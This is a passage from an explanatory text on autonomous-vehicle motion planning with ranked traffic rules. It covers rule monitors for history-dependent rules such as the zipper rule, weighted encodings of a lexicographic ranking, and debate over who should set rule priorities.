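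*Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that a constrained MDP can be rewritten as a series of lexicographic problems with slack. The method of Wray and colleagues computes a value for every state. With this method, solving the New York map, which has only 3,608 states, took four and a half hours on an ordinary processor and nine minutes on a graphics card. A highway planner with 10^17 states cannot compute a value for each one, so it has to search a tree instead.

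### Rules that depend on the past

The tree search by Esterle and colleagues ranks traffic rules in merging traffic. One is the zipper rule, under which drivers in a continuing lane let cars from an ending lane merge one at a time. Suppose the ego vehicle is in the continuing lane, with one car ahead of it and another beside it in the ending lane. If the car ahead has just merged, the ego vehicle has already let someone in and may go next. If the car ahead was in the continuing lane all along, the ego vehicle must let the car beside it merge.

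The positions and speeds can be identical in both cases, so a planner whose state contains only these cannot determine whether closing the gap breaks the rule. Such a state violates the *Markov property*, the assumption that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state and the reward. The Bellman equation depends on this assumption. Without it, both cases would share one action value Q(s, a), although the penalty applies in only one.

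Adding a *rule monitor*, the automaton that tracks a rule's forbidden sequence, to the state restores the property. For the zipper rule, a simplified monitor could have one state for "nobody let in yet" and another for "one car let in". If q is the monitor's state and L(s′) lists the facts that are true in the next traffic state, such as "a car has merged ahead", then

z = (s, q), and q′ = update(q, L(s′))

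The penalty now depends only on the combined state z and what happens next. Each node of the search tree stores its own q, so adding a node takes one update per rule.

The standard automaton stays in its failure state once a vehicle breaks a rule of the form "always p", because nothing the vehicle does later can satisfy the formula. Esterle and colleagues made one change, resetting the automaton after each violation so that a vehicle that overtakes on the right twice receives two penalties.

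Esterle and colleagues' search keeps a separate average reward for each rank and compares actions in order of rank. A strict comparison would be too sensitive to random samples. Suppose a collision scores −1,000 and one of 500 simulated futures for an action ends in a collision. The action's average collision score is −2, so it would rank below any action with no sampled collision, however bad that other action was otherwise. The search therefore treats two actions as equal on a rule if both score above a threshold. With a threshold of −5, the planner would ignore estimated collision risks below 0.5%.

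The search was tested in simulations that started from recorded positions in real merging traffic. Each vehicle took a turn as the ego vehicle, while a rule-based driver model controlled the others. There were almost no collisions. Without the zipper rule in its ranking, the planner violated it in about 25% of runs, and adding only a safe-distance rule reduced this slightly. With both rules in the ranking, there were no zipper violations, and the ego vehicle kept a safe distance in most runs. Many of the remaining distance violations occurred because the vehicles started too close together.

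Reversing the order of the two rules hardly changed the results, because the vehicle could keep both. The experiment therefore supports modelling the rules explicitly, but it did not test how ranking the rules affects driving when they conflict. The planner predicted other drivers' behaviour with the same model that controlled them. It also used the same rule monitors as the evaluation, so an error in translating a rule into a formula would not have appeared in the results.

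### Turning a ranking into one cost

Most optimisation programs minimise a single number. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, found weights that preserve a ranking exactly, provided that each rule has only a few levels of violation. Their example is close to the van scene, with a broken-down vehicle blocking the lane. Collision has levels 0 and 1, lack of progress 0 to 6, and leaving the lane 0 to 3. The cost is

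32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane

| Plan | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, slightly further ahead | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The two lower rules can add at most 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, so they cannot outweigh a collision at 32. A large enough weight works because the possible gain has an upper limit, as with the finite penalties that keep a vehicle inside the viability kernel. In a larger test with 12 rules, most with 31 levels of violation, the weight on collisions was 2^50, or about 10^15.

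The levels also keep tiny differences from affecting the choice. With exact progress values, the plan that ends slightly further ahead would have been chosen, even though it never returns to its lane. But coarse levels can hide differences that matter. With only two levels for collisions, a light bump and a fatal crash count the same, so the lower-ranked rules decide between them.

Halder and colleagues compared this single-cost method with solving for one rule at a time in 1,750 simulated scenarios. The rule-by-rule method found no plan that met its limits in 51.3% of them. Such a plan always exists, because the solution for one rule also meets the limits for the next. The failures must therefore come from the solver's random sampling. In the other scenarios, the two methods produced plans of almost equal quality, but the single-cost method took 0.38 s on average and the rule-by-rule method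 took 4.9 s. Even 0.38 s is nearly twice the 0.2 s for which the vehicle follows each plan.

If violations can take any value, large weights no longer guarantee the priority order. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sorted nine kinds of rule into four tiers (safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency), with weights from 1 to 100 million. They call the result a "priority bias" because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a safety violation. The penalty grows with the square of the violation, so very small violations add almost no penalty, even in the top tier. Only the limits on acceleration, steering and speed are hard.

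They accepted this to reduce computing time. The median was 28 ms, and a time limit kept the maximum at 104 ms. In 150 scenarios based on Waymo recordings, the planner relaxed its collision margin in 2.5% of steps and its road-edge margin in 4.9%. On average, it followed 16 safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded human drivers, but it complied with the speed limit 2.3 percentage points less often and stayed on the drivable surface 2.1 points less often.

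### Who should set the ranking

In a simulated experiment by Censi and colleagues, changing one priority changed which vehicle the car hit. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead of the car, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed.

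Censi and colleagues argue that engineers should not make such choices. They want national or global regulation, set after public debate, to fix the priorities for safety and liability and leave the rest to manufacturers. The UK Highway Code offers some precedent for a public ranking, since it gives road users who can do the most harm the greatest responsibility for reducing danger. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) builds on the Code. However, this ranking covers road users and does not settle whether a car may cross a solid line to pass a van.

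A regulator would struggle to write the whole ranking. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering Massachusetts or Singapore fully would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules at the time. Rules also differ between countries. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) contrasts the UK ban on turning at a red light with US rules that allow some such turns. The right order can also depend on the vehicle. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving with ranked rules, gives the example of an ambulance, which may put progress above road rules and drive against traffic.

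Wongpiromsarn suggests that the regulator supply the rulebook and the designer add a risk measure and threshold for each rule. This leaves the designer with a good deal of power. In the van example, a collision threshold of 1 in a million lets the car pass, while 1 in 10 million makes it wait, even though the public ranking is the same. A regulator that wants to control how much risk cars take would also have to set the thresholds.

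### Whether a ranked rule is still hard

A ranked rule resembles a hard constraint only against the goals ranked below it. If comfort and travel time rank below the rule against crossing a line, no gain in either can justify a crossing. But a higher-ranked rule can override it, so if escaping a blockage ranks higher, the planner may cross the line whenever that frees it. Only the top rule cannot be overridden, and even that rule doesn't forbid anything outright. Rulebooks contain "*no* concept of infeasibility", as Censi and colleagues put it. If every option leads to a collision, the planner chooses the least bad one. This is useful in an emergency, but it means the planner always returns a plan, even when it has found no safe one.

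A ranking can also permit violations that the planner could have avoided. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long lorry as it approaches a traffic sign that restricts overtaking. A planner with a short horizon detects the problem too late to comply. It then breaks the lower-ranked rule, as the ranking allows, although a planner with a longer horizon could have stayed behind the lorry.

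Designers can combine the two approaches by applying a hard safety check first and ranking only the options that pass. In the van example, the check would rule out passing in front of the oncoming car, and the ranking would then choose between waiting and crossing the line later. Halder and colleagues also propose that a human operator or an automated verifier approve each plan that deliberately breaks a rule, and that the vehicle carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is not given. If an operator must approve the plan, the car stays behind the van until the operator responds.
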